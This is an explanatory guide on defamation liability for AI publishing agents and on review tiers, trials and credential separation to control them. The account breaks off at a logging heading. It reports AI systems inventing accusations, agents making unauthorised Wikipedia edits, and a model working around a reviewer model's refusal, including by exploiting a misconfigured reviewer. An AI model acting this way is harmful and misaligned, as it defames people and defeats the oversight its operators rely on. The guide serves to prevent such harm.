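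On 29 February 2024, the Kiel Regional Court ruled on an online company register whose software collected official notices and turned them into entries without anyone reading them. The software had attached a notice to the wrong firm and reported that a solvent company faced deletion for lack of assets. The operator argued that the mistake had happened automatically. The court treated the entry as the operator's own statement, because the operator had chosen to publish through software, and ordered it to stop. The system was far simpler than a modern language model, but the setup was the same as for any agent that turns a data feed into public statements.

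The Hamburg Regional Court (*Landgericht*, or LG) applied similar reasoning to Grok in *Campact v. xAI*. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account replied to a German user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaigning association Campact, which denies receiving any government money, directly or indirectly. On 23 September, the court issued an interim order prohibiting xAI from repeating the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). The post was still online almost seven weeks after Grok wrote it, and the court considered the matter urgent enough to decide without a hearing.

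xAI had to prove that the claim was true because, in context, it damaged Campact's reputation. xAI had an opportunity to respond and submitted nothing on the point. The court also rejected the idea that people discount what an AI account writes. Grok itself described its statements as based on facts, so users would give them more weight, not less. As for responsibility, the court held that xAI ran the account and had adopted the statements by presenting them there.

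That last step matters most for publishing agents. It depends only on whose account published the sentence, not on who trained the model or how the sentence was produced. The decision is a limited precedent, though, because it is a short interim order and xAI did not contest the facts.

The court's approach to jurisdiction should also concern operators outside Germany. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that the court relied on the post itself, which was in German, answered a German user and was about a German association, rather than on X being available in Germany. An agent that replies in each user's language could therefore subject its operator to courts in countries the operator never considered.

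The fullest legal reasoning so far comes from a Munich case about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's search box suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices, including luring customers into subscriptions. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

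The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced a similar text.

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, Munich Regional Court I granted most of the interim order the companies wanted. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information and so had to act only once someone reported an obvious violation. German courts apply that rule to ordinary search links because no search engine could check the whole web. The Munich judges declined to extend it to the overviews because the software had summarised its sources in its own words and under its own headings, and had drawn connections that none of the sources contained.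 Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could check each overview against its source pages. People could also use the search engine without the feature. If Google were not responsible, the companies would have had nobody to sue, since no linked website had made the accusation.

Google had to prove the claims that damaged the companies' reputation. It pointed to complaints on review sites, but the court would not accept anonymous reviews as proof, and noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims at all. The overview had also linked the publisher to a debt-collection firm. The court did not consider that claim damaging in itself, so the publisher had to disprove it. The publisher did not do so and lost on that point.

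The judges also gave the overview's opinions less protection than usual. Calling a business "dubious" is partly a value judgement, which German law protects strongly. When the court weighed this opinion against the publisher's rights, it took into account that an algorithm had produced the opinion and that it expressed nobody's belief. As in England, the law may give an operator weaker protection for opinions that no person held.

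Google had replaced the overview with a more accurate one before the hearing. That did not end the case, because the software might produce the old statements again and Google had not signed an undertaking that set a penalty for repeating them. An operator in Germany therefore can't count on deletion alone to end a legal claim.

The court left open whether a duty to check an overview should arise only after somebody complains, which bears directly on pre-release review. It said the question might be worth considering but did not have to decide it, since the companies had complained and Google still hadn't compared the text with its sources. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reads the ruling more broadly, as rejecting the whole arrangement under which a company need only act on complaints. That reading fits the court's main finding that Google was directly responsible,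 but a higher court could reasonably take the narrower one.

TCI Law also objects that if a company must prevent false accusations before anyone complains, its safest course is to have its AI write nothing negative about anybody, and then the AI can't tell a worried user that an email looks like fraud. This is a serious problem for a search engine, which has to answer whatever people ask, but less serious for an agent that posts on its own account, because its operator can hold negative statements about named people for human review and release the rest.

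The Munich ruling is provisional, and Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling* on 12 June that Google would appeal. Within days of that ruling, a Berlin court ruled on a perfume distributor's trade mark and competition claim over AI-generated search answers. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the two courts took different approaches, but both asked whether people would understand the output as the provider's own statement. That question is easier to answer for an account that carries the operator's name and has no other author than for a search page.

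### The American cases

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the best-known American decision. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced an invented summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

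Inforrm sets out three grounds, each sufficient by itself. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew ChatGPT's limits. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone actual malice. He also had no damages to recover, since Riehl was the only recipient and did not believe the accusation. The first and third grounds would have been far harder for an operator to argue if its agent had posted the same sentence to a public account.

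The claimant in *Starbuck v. Google* had complained to Google before the statements at issue appeared. Starbuck first complained publicly about false answers in December 2023, in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but by February 2024 she had written that she could not help and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over begin on 14 August.

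On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. Judge Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the false claims and reached people who could have corrected them but did nothing. If Starbuck can prove that, it would be evidence of actual malice. He has not proved it yet, and the court did not have the contents of the letters. Adams also did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had agreed, for this motion only, to assume that it can. Google must now go through discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. Discovery alone can be expensive, and an operator with no record of how it handled complaints would be in a weak position.

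In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois, Thomas Durkin, let part of a second lawsuit over AI Overviews proceed. The plaintiff, James Keene, whose work as an undercover informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed a new complaint on 14 October, alleging further false statements as late as 28 September 2026. He also alleges that Google apologised to him privately and blamed an error by its AI. The court is treating him as a limited public figure, someone who is a public figure only in connection with a particular matter, so he too has to prove actual malice.

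*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may be more relevant to ordinary people and businesses. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company whose legal name is LTL LED, sued in state court after a Google AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. A private company would normally have to prove only negligence, so a court would have to consider how much checking is reasonable for machine-written text. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes the early dispute over where to hear the case, including its transfer to federal court and Wolf River's request in July 2025 to send it back.

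Google said it had "acted quickly to fix" the error, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* found that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the claim about the attorney general. Keene and Starbuck make similar allegations. A newspaper can correct its website by changing one page, but a model can repeat the falsehood in new words. An operator who learns of an error therefore needs a way to delete the post and a check that blocks the claim in future drafts.

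### Why disclaimers helped OpenAI but not Google or xAI

A disclaimer can affect a legal claim because readers may then take the statement as a guess rather than a fact. In countries where liability depends on fault, it can also be evidence that the defendant took some care. OpenAI benefited from both effects. After discovery, it could show which warnings Riehl had seen, and Walters did not rebut its expert witness. Riehl also acted in line with the warnings by checking the answer and rejecting it.

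Google has made the same argument about disclaimers at an earlier stage of its cases, so far without success. Adams would not rely on the disclaimers because nobody had established their wording or placement, and the users who read about Starbuck might not have seen them. In Keene's case, the parties disputed whether a disclaimer appeared at all. Neither court has held that disclaimers are worthless, so Google may still win on this point once there is evidence.

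The Munich judges were less receptive when Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. They answered that being able to check a false statement does not excuse it, just as a newspaper can't defend a misleading front page by pointing to the article inside. The overview made a complete statement and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. TCI Law describes a small grey note at the end of current overviews warning that AI responses may include mistakes, but the judgment does not make clear whether the note was there in January. In any case, a defendant can't rely on a disclaimer to show it was not at fault where the claimant does not have to prove fault.

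In the Hamburg case, the account's claims to be factually accurate counted against xAI. An operator who advertises an agent as reliable should expect a court to cite the advertisement against them, even if they also warn that the agent may be wrong.

Disclaimers are even weaker for public posts than for private chats. Somebody who opens a chatbot has chosen to use it and has probably seen its warnings, but readers of a post may not know that a machine wrote it. People also repost it or share screenshots, which don't include a warning in the account's profile. Even readers who know that an AI wrote a post may believe it. MJ Rathbun persuaded some readers although its identity as an AI was central to the story. X's "Automated" label doesn't solve this problem, because it identifies who posted something but not whether it is true. A warning inside each post would be better, but few judges are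 likely to accept that readers ignored an accusation of fraud because "this may be false" appeared beneath it.

### Operator, developer and platform

In the Grok, Google and OpenAI cases, the defendant had developed the model and also ran the service, so none of them settles who is liable when a private person runs somebody else's model. The Hamburg reasoning suggests that the operator is, because the operator presents the words on their account. The Munich judges also relied on Google's control over its algorithms, and a small operator has no such control over a model it rents. But the operator chooses the topics, writes the instructions and decides whether anyone reads the drafts, so a court asking who could have prevented a particular post would probably look at the operator first. A claim against the developer seems more plausible if the model keeps inventing the same accusation after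 the developer has heard about it.

The platform is usually the hardest party to sue for damages, at least in the United States, because Section 230 shields it. This makes anonymous operators a problem. If Shambaugh had wanted to sue over MJ Rathbun's post, he would first have had to find out who ran the agent. X's rule that automated accounts must name their operator helps people whom agents write about, if X enforces it.

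### Does reviewing posts increase the operator's liability?

Some operators may hear that it is safer not to review an agent's posts, because a company that reads no drafts cannot know that one is false, while a company that reviews some posts takes responsibility for all of them. The argument has a respectable source in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 New York court decision. Prodigy ran online bulletin boards and, unlike some competitors, enforced content guidelines and used software to screen for offensive language. An anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The court held that Prodigy's moderation made it a publisher, as responsible for the message as a newspaper would be. Four years earlier, a federal court had found the rival service CompuServe not liable for material it had not reviewed. After these two decisions, a company could sensibly have concluded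 that it should stop moderating.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A platform can therefore moderate without becoming liable for what it misses. This rule defeated the claim against AOL in *Zeran*.

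Section 230 protects a service only for information provided by "another" content provider, and the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. An operator who wrote the instructions an agent followed in composing a post seems to fit that definition. The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the same view of AI companies. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with him recorded six days after the Starbuck ruling, covers why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. Google's motion in the Starbuck case rested on publication, actual malice and damages, and did not rely on Section 230.

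An operator could argue that an agent that copies a user's words exactly is closer to passing on someone else's information. The users who manipulated Grok in August 2026, for example, had supplied the words it repeated. An operator might also argue that the developer's model, not the operator, created the text, but the phrase "in part" makes that difficult for anyone who wrote the agent's instructions. An operator would be unwise to count on winning either argument.

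Without Section 230, the argument against reviewing an agent's output before publication depends on the ordinary rules of fault, which give it little support. The argument is strongest when the claimant is a public figure in the United States, who must prove actual malice, meaning knowledge that the statement was false or recklessness about whether it was. But a reviewer can read a false sentence without knowing it is false, and one who approves a plausible error in good faith does not have actual malice. The risk arises when a reviewer has serious doubts and publishes anyway. The same presumably applies when a program flags a sentence as unsupported and the system posts it regardless, leaving a log for the claimant's lawyers to find, so an operator who installs a check has to act on its results.

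Refusing to review an agent's output can also count as recklessness, since the US Supreme Court has treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. A private claimant needs to prove only negligence, which the absence of any review is likely to help establish. In Germany a court can order an operator to stop without finding fault, so not knowing about the output is no defence to such an order, and the Munich judges held the lack of checking against Google. Operators also tend to find out about the output eventually. Starbuck, Keene and the Munich publisher all complained, which gave the company in each case notice whether or not anybody had read the original output.

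### Laws that require labels or review

Defamation law gives operators a reason to review posts but does not require them to. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring review. It obliges businesses and other organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated by AI. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since amended parts of the Act, so operators should check the current text. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so many hobbyists' agents would probably be exempt.

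The label is unnecessary if the text has both gone through human review or editorial control and been published under the editorial responsibility of a person or organisation, which accepts that it decides what is published and answers for it. An automated filter alone does not count as human review or editorial control, and naming an editor who never sees the drafts probably doesn't either. The exemption covers only text. Realistic fake images, audio and video need disclosure even if an editor approved them, though the rules are lighter for art and satire.

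The Act does not specify how thorough the review has to be. The European Commission's first draft of a code of practice on labelling, published in December 2025, would have organisations relying on the exemption keep records of who held editorial responsibility and how the review took place. Such records are worth keeping whatever the final wording, because without them an operator would struggle to show that a person reviewed a given post. They also make it easy to detect reviewers who approve hundreds of drafts a minute.

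An operator can comply with Article 50(4) by labelling everything its agent publishes, without reviewing any of it. For an agent that posts river levels, this may be sensible. But labelling alone gives little protection against a defamation claim, and the Munich court held that the AI Act did not displace the publisher's rights under German law. An operator who chooses the exemption instead accepts editorial responsibility, which makes it nearly impossible to argue later that the words were somebody else's.

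New York's proposed FAIR News Act, as introduced in early 2026, goes further for news organisations. It would require them both to label material that generative AI substantially created and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. Reviewed material would still need a label. Such a law would probably face a First Amendment challenge because it regulates how newspapers edit what they publish.

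## Deciding which output needs which level of review

Few laws tell an operator which posts to review, so most operators have to decide for themselves. Giving every post the same review wastes effort on rainfall figures and leaves less for accusations. An operator can instead sort output into risk tiers. A risk tier is a class of output that gets the same level of review, set by how likely and how serious an error would be. Four tiers are enough for most agents:

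- Free release: the agent posts without any check of the individual item.
- Automated check: a program examines the finished item and can hold or block it.
- Human approval: a person reads the finished item and decides whether to release it.
- Never published by an agent: the system blocks the item, and anyone who wants to publish it has to write and post it themselves.

### Sorting the output

The operator starts by listing everything the agent can make public, including replies, pictures and anything it could type into a form on somebody else's website. Beside each entry goes the worst believable mistake and who would suffer from it. From this list the operator decides what to bar altogether and which features call for a person. A program outside the agent then applies those decisions to every finished draft:

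1. If the operator has barred this kind of item, block it.
2. If the draft has a feature that calls for human approval, hold it.
3. If a model composed any of the wording, run the automated check.
4. Release whatever remains.

A draft that the program cannot classify goes to a person. The program has to classify the draft itself because the topic of a request is a poor guide to the answer, as Grok's replies to questions about baseball showed.

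For the same reason, very little of what a language model writes is suitable for release without review. A chatty weather forecast written by a model could include an accusation of fraud, which can't happen with a template where only the temperature is filled in.

### Features that raise the tier

The settings below are a cautious starting point. An operator with good evidence about its own agent can move them.

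| Feature of the draft | Lowest tier | When to be stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Names a living person | Automated check | Human approval if it says anything negative or private |
| Alleges wrongdoing by a person or organisation | Human approval | Never, if there is no source for a reviewer to check |
| Shows a real person's image | Human approval | Never, if the image is sexual |
| Gives health, election or emergency information | Human approval | Never, if it advises one person on their treatment |
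| Answers a hostile user | Automated check | Human approval if it repeats the user's claims |
| Cannot be withdrawn | One tier above what the content needs | A second reviewer if the item already needs human approval |
| Reaches a large audience | One tier above what the content needs | A second reviewer if the item already needs human approval |

Naming a person makes mistaken identity possible, as in the Kiel and Munich cases, though a name does little harm by itself and some outputs, such as football reports, need names. Under the 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, bots may not assign people to categories, and operators are to check the list of articles by hand before a bot adds a sensitive category.

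Readers may act on incorrect health, election or emergency information before a correction reaches them, and a correction can't undo a wrong dose or a missed polling day. Delaying an emergency notice can also do harm, so an exact copy of an official notice, with its time of issue, can reasonably go out after an automated check. If the agent paraphrases the notice, a person should review the paraphrase before it is published.

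An operator can sample ordinary drafts to estimate how often the agent errs by accident, but that rate understates the risk from a hostile user, who can try many wordings and share the one that works. The agent does not have to answer, and staying silent usually does the operator no harm, so the check on replies to users can be strict even if it stops many harmless ones.

An operator can delete a web page but not a sent email, a phone notification or a sentence spoken live. Audience size is harder to predict, since even a post from a small account can spread. Where the item will appear is a more practical guide, and anything bound for a home page or a notification to all subscribers belongs in a higher review tier.

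### When a review is worth its cost

For cases that the table leaves open, the operator can compare what a review would save with what it would cost. Review pays when:

chance of a bad item × share of bad items caught × harm from a bad item > cost of the review + cost of the delay

The cost of delay should include the cost of wrongly stopping good items. The two examples here use invented dollar figures to illustrate the arithmetic.

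| | Routine weather post | Post accusing a named person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad item | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Share caught | 80% | 80% |
| Harm from a bad item | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm prevented per item | 0.16 | 800 |
| Cost of review and delay | 1 | 40 |
| Harm remaining per item after review | 0.04 | 200 |

Reviewing the weather post costs more than it saves, while reviewing the accusation saves twenty times its cost. Every input is a guess, so it helps to ask how wrong the inputs would have to be to change these results. Reviewing the weather post would be worthwhile if one post in 1,600 were bad, or if a bad one did $12,500 of harm. Reviewing the accusation would stop being worthwhile only if fewer than one in 1,000 were bad, or if the harm fell below $2,500. An operator should therefore check the estimates for the weather post more carefully than those for the accusation.

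An automated check can be worth its cost even when human review is not. If a program costs one cent per post and catches half of the faulty weather posts, it prevents an average of ten cents of harm per post checked. When a program has already screened the drafts, the operator should credit a human reviewer only with catching errors the program missed.

The last row of the table also helps the operator decide whether to publish an accusation at all. Even after a worthwhile review, each accusation carries $200 of expected harm, on top of the $40 spent checking it, so the operator should publish it only if it is worth more than $240 to somebody. A newspaper's investigation may be worth that much, but an agent's passing remark about a stranger almost never is, which is the best argument for the "never" tier.

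### Where the test misleads

Expected-loss calculations are unreliable for rare catastrophes because nobody can measure how likely they are. Suppose an agent that posts for a large listed company has a one-in-a-million chance per post of falsely announcing that the company is bankrupt, and that this would do $10 million of harm. If review catches 80% of such mistakes, it is worth $8 a post. If the true chance is one in 100,000, review is worth $80 a post. A record of 10,000 posts without such a mistake is consistent with either probability. The average loss per post also doesn't reflect that the whole loss would arrive at once. Operators would be safer setting the tier by the worst believable outcome, and requiring human approval wherever they could neither repair the damage nor pay for it.

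The test also treats errors as independent, but they often occur together. One evening in March 2026, the US Geological Survey's automatic system issued notices of several earthquakes in Northern California that had not happened. SFist (2026) reported that the *Sacramento Bee*'s earthquake bot turned such notices into articles. The Survey quickly removed its notices, but some of the newspaper's articles stayed up, with links to the deleted pages.

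A reviewer who compared each article with its source that evening would have approved them all, because the source was wrong too. Review can therefore go from catching 80% of bad items to catching none when bad items are most numerous. The Survey also deleted a false report of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada within moments in December 2025, according to Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. A bot that waited ten minutes and rechecked the notice would probably have avoided most of these errors. An automatic stop, which halts output when a measured limit is crossed, could also have paused the bot after an unusual number of earthquakes in an hour.

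The *Bee*'s wildfire bot made a different kind of mistake that Wednesday when it reported a fire in Ventura County, California, apparently confusing it with one in Valencia County, New Mexico. A second source would have helped at once. The state's fire agency noticed the error and told the newspaper.

Finally, an operator that counts only its own losses will review too little. Suppose the people its agent accuses rarely sue, so the operator expects to lose $1,000 from a false accusation. The review then saves the operator $16 and costs $40, so the operator skips it, even though the person accused still loses $50,000. Scott Shambaugh was not a customer of MJ Rathbun's operator, so he could not have taken his business elsewhere. The harm figure should include what everyone loses, whether or not they can make the operator pay.

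### How publishers sort

Publishers made these decisions long before language models. At the BBC, a programme maker with a difficult editorial question takes it to a more senior editor or the editorial policy team, and must do so for some subjects. Under the 2025 rules, for example, staff should refer some proposals to feature a politician, and any documentary or drama that expresses a singular view on a controversial subject, to the chief adviser on politics, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

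In the BBC's practice, the subject triggers the referral, so nobody has to spot an error first. An operator can copy this with a list of triggers, a named person to receive held drafts, and a rule that a draft stays unpublished until that person answers. The BBC also expects producers to recognise difficult cases, but an agent may not, so the triggers should be in a program outside the agent.

The Associated Press (AP) moved a class of stories from human approval to automatic release. In July 2014 it began publishing company earnings stories that software from Automated Insights wrote from financial data. At first a person checked every story, and an AP editor told Poynter (2014) that "the tap isn't fully open yet". Testing turned up a fair number of errors, which the AP and its suppliers fixed. By the following year the software was producing more than 3,000 stories a quarter, ten times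 what staff had written by hand. In White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, the AP said it now made far fewer errors than before, nearly all of them from wrong numbers in the data. It gave no count, but the claim is plausible for stories that follow a template.

In July 2015 an automated story reported that Netflix had earned 6 cents a share when analysts expected 32. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* suggests that the software used the forecast from before the split. The comparable forecast was about 4 cents, which Netflix had beaten. Business Insider's *Humans* points out that the story also said the shares had fallen 71% that year, when the price had doubled. The split explains this figure too, because a doubled price divided by seven is two-sevenths of the original, an apparent fall of 71%.

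A rule that held any story with a very large price change, or with earnings far from the forecast, would have sent this one to an editor and let most of the others through, so the AP did not need to go back to reading 3,000 stories. Free release works better with such exceptions because a template's assumptions fail on unusual items.

The *Los Angeles Times* used exceptions the other way round, so its most alarming earthquake articles got the least review. Its program Quakebot wrote short articles from the Geological Survey's email alerts. According to Business Insider's *How An LA Times Reporter Got An Algorithm To Write Articles*, Quakebot automatically published an article about a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Los Angeles, while articles about smaller ones went to the copy desk.

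On 21 June 2017, researchers correcting the recorded location of a 1925 earthquake accidentally set off an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara. Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017) recounts that the Los Angeles Times' Quakebot article appeared a minute later. The Times told the press-ethics site iMediaEthics that an editor reviewed each Quakebot article before publication, but that would have left the editor about a minute, and the timing fits automatic publication better. The article's log includes a note at 4:55 p.m., three minutes after publication, that the report was wrong, though Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* puts the retraction at 20 minutes.

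Speed was the reason for letting the biggest earthquakes through, but it mattered less than it seems. The newspaper later noted that people in Los Angeles would have felt a real earthquake before the alert arrived by email. A five-minute delay would have lost the newspaper its lead over competitors but endangered hardly anyone. A quick check of the alert's date or the Survey's website would also have stopped the article, because the alert was dated 2025, eight years in the future, and the earthquake never appeared on the website. The Survey later added a step in which a person confirms such alerts.

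### Politico and the newsroom rules of 2026

When management and staff disagree about whether AI output needs review at all, the dispute can end in arbitration, as it did at Politico. During the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, Politico published live summaries written by AI. A second tool wrote reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers. The journalists' union took Politico to arbitration over both, and on 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its contract with the union.

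According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitration found that the summaries appeared near the top of the home page without human editing, outside the normal content system, and that Politico left their factual errors uncorrected. It also found that the subscriber reports went out with no editorial review. This account comes from the winning side, since NewsGuild is the union's parent body and Press Gazette attributes the same findings to the union. The ruling doesn't bind other publishers, as it interprets one contract, which required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering and 60 days' notice of certain new tools.

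An operator should set the review tier by what an item contains and where it appears, regardless of which department built the tool. Roush (2025) reports in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* that management had argued experimental tools fell outside the contract's editorial standards. A deputy editor-in-chief said that the report tool sat "outside the newsroom", but readers could hardly be expected to know that, since the text carried Politico's name.

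According to MediaPost, the summary tool was subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. Editors in that position are correcting text that the public can already see, so their work doesn't count as human approval. Politico has since agreed to close the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

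Newsrooms still had no common rule in 2026. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes some newsrooms where journalists use tools like ChatGPT with no formal policy, and others with written guidelines, committees and human oversight of AI-generated content. It also cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which efficiency was the most common measure of AI's success. A newsroom that measures only the time it saves has data for just one side of the cost test.

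The BBC's rules are stricter. Broadcast's *The BBC has set out new rules for applying AI to shows* reports that in January 2025 they barred generative AI from creating news and current affairs content and from factual research. The executive who chairs the BBC's AI steering group told IBC, a broadcasting trade body, that for permitted uses, faster work "does not remove the need for human oversight". The BBC also labels AI-assisted live text commentaries.

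Social platforms offer operators less help with sorting output for review. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published rules of 40 popular platforms and found that just over two-thirds explicitly covered AI-generated content. Most of those focused on disclosure and on applying their existing content rules. An operator can follow these rules and still not know which drafts a person should read.

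### Approving the agent instead of each item

Wikipedia has long let bots edit without a person approving each change. Before a bot starts, its operator files a request that states exactly what the bot will do. A group of experienced volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, usually allows a short trial, during which the operator reviews the edits and repairs any mistakes. If the trial goes well and other editors support the task, the group approves it. One editor compares the approval to a driving licence, because the group can revoke it and it doesn't permit anyone to break the rules.

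A Wikipedia bot's licence covers one task, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. A bot should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute, and except for the most urgent work, it should run slowly enough for people to review its edits. Administrators can block a bot that strays from its approved task. Unsupervised bots generally may not even correct spelling, because the right correction depends on context. Wikipedia makes an exception for bots that undo vandalism, and the community has accepted a certain rate of false alarms from them.

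An operator can license its own agent in the same way, using the cost test to decide how long the trial should be. If an agent publishes *n* items without an error, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 50 error-free posts would therefore rule out only error rates above about 6%. The weather post above justified human review only if more than one in 1,600 was bad, and showing that the rate is lower than that takes about 4,800 error-free posts. At 48 posts a day this would take 100 days, but the agent could draft the same number from past weather data much sooner.

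The agent that accuses people would fail such a trial. Review of its accusations is worthwhile until fewer than one in 1,000 is false, and establishing that rate would take 3,000 accusations without an error. At an error rate of one in 50, the operator should expect about 60 of those 3,000 to be false.

Licensing is enough when the task is narrow, mistakes are small and easy to undo, and the trial resembles the work that follows. Somebody also has to keep watching, since errors from a faulty feed may not appear in any trial. Unlike most older bots, a language-model agent can change everything it writes after a new model version, an edited instruction or a false memory, so its licence should lapse whenever one of these occurs. An agent that keeps refetching its instructions, as on Moltbook, could never hold a licence for long.

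*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against text from large language models in new or existing articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad".

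Licensing also restrains only the operators who apply. Earlier that March, an agent called TomWikiAssist, built with Claude and OpenClaw, had written several articles without approval before volunteers recognised its prose and blocked it. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* notes that Wikipedia's rules relied on bots being recognisable by their speed or volume, while this one edited at a human pace. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, said OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits to wikis on its platforms. Unlike Wikipedia, an operator can withhold the password or token for its own account until the agent has passed the trial.

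## Controlling access to the publishing account

Review tiers and trials restrain an agent only if it can't post without them, so the agent shouldn't hold the publishing credential (the account's password, token or key). A separate program, the release service, holds the credential. The agent sends its drafts to the release service, which posts only those that have passed the check their tier requires.

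### Separating drafting from publishing

The agent needs only one publishing tool, which submits a draft's text, any picture and the intended destination. The release service stores the draft, determines its tier, waits for a reviewer if the tier requires one, and then sends the posting request itself. The service should run on a different machine from the agent, or at least under a user account whose files the agent can't read. X advises developers to store credentials in a secret manager or in environment variables (settings the operating system passes to a program) rather than in their code. This protects the credentials from people who read the code, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine can often read the environment variables.

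Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google's browser agent signs in to sites through Chrome's password manager, so the model has no direct access to stored passwords. Once Chrome has signed in, however, the agent can act on the site as the user. Besides hiding the password from the model, an operator should therefore keep the agent's browser signed out of the publishing account and keep the agent away from the mailbox that receives password resets.

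MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's private data but did not protect anyone else. According to The Shamblog, the agent's code changes, comments and blog posts all went through GitHub's command-line tool, so the access it needed to submit code also let it publish posts. If the blog had required separate permission, the operator could have required approval for posts without restricting the agent's coding.

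The separation also has to hold when the agent tries to bypass it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes trials that began just after a second model had refused one of the agent's actions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of trials at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol mostly retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of trials it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. An operator who uses several models, or switches to a cheaper one, can't assume they will all behave as Astra did.

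### Approving one exact item

An approval should cover one text, one picture and one destination. When a reviewer approves a draft, the release service can compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if any of the three changes. It computes the hash again just before posting and holds the item if the two hashes differ. An agent that corrects a comma therefore needs a new approval. This is inconvenient, but deleting a single "not" can turn a denial into an accusation, and the service can't reliably identify which small edits matter.

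The approval should cover the destination as well as the text, because where a post appears can change its meaning. Postoria's *How to build an AI social media agent with human review*, a guide from a vendor of publishing software, warns that faulty instructions or stale context can put a real post on the wrong account. A reply's meaning also depends on the post it answers. "Yes, that's true" is harmless under a weather report but defamatory under an accusation of fraud, so the reviewer should see both the reply and the original post, and the hash should include both.

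The service should keep its own copy of any image, since the image at a web address can change between approval and posting. Each approval should also work only once and expire after a set time, because the agent could otherwise publish something out of date, such as the previous day's storm warning.

Some products have users approve a type of action instead of each individual action. Zapier makes software that connects other companies' applications. According to its developer documentation, a user can approve a rule, and later requests "of the same shape" go through without another prompt. This is reasonable for reading a calendar, but for posting it means the user approves text that hasn't been written yet.

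### Listing permitted destinations

The release service should reject every destination that the operator has not listed in advance. The agent's other tools need a similar restriction, because a browser can publish through any web form it can reach. Parker describes a design for Chrome with two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component decides which sites go on the lists, and the agent can't add a site without that component's approval. The component receives no web page content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. Google at first built a simpler version that tracked only the second list.

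A list of permitted sites is often too coarse for publishing. Permission to use GitHub would have covered MJ Rathbun's code, its comments on other people's projects and its blog. Each entry should name the account or page and the permitted action, such as "new posts on the company blog" or "replies from the support account".

An agent can also disclose private information by reading web pages. When it opens a web address it wrote itself, the address can contain private text, which the site's owner receives. Chrome therefore restricts model-written addresses to ones known to be public. An operator without such a filter can limit the agent to a fixed set of sources, which is easy for a weather agent but much harder for one that answers questions on any topic.

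### Keeping a log

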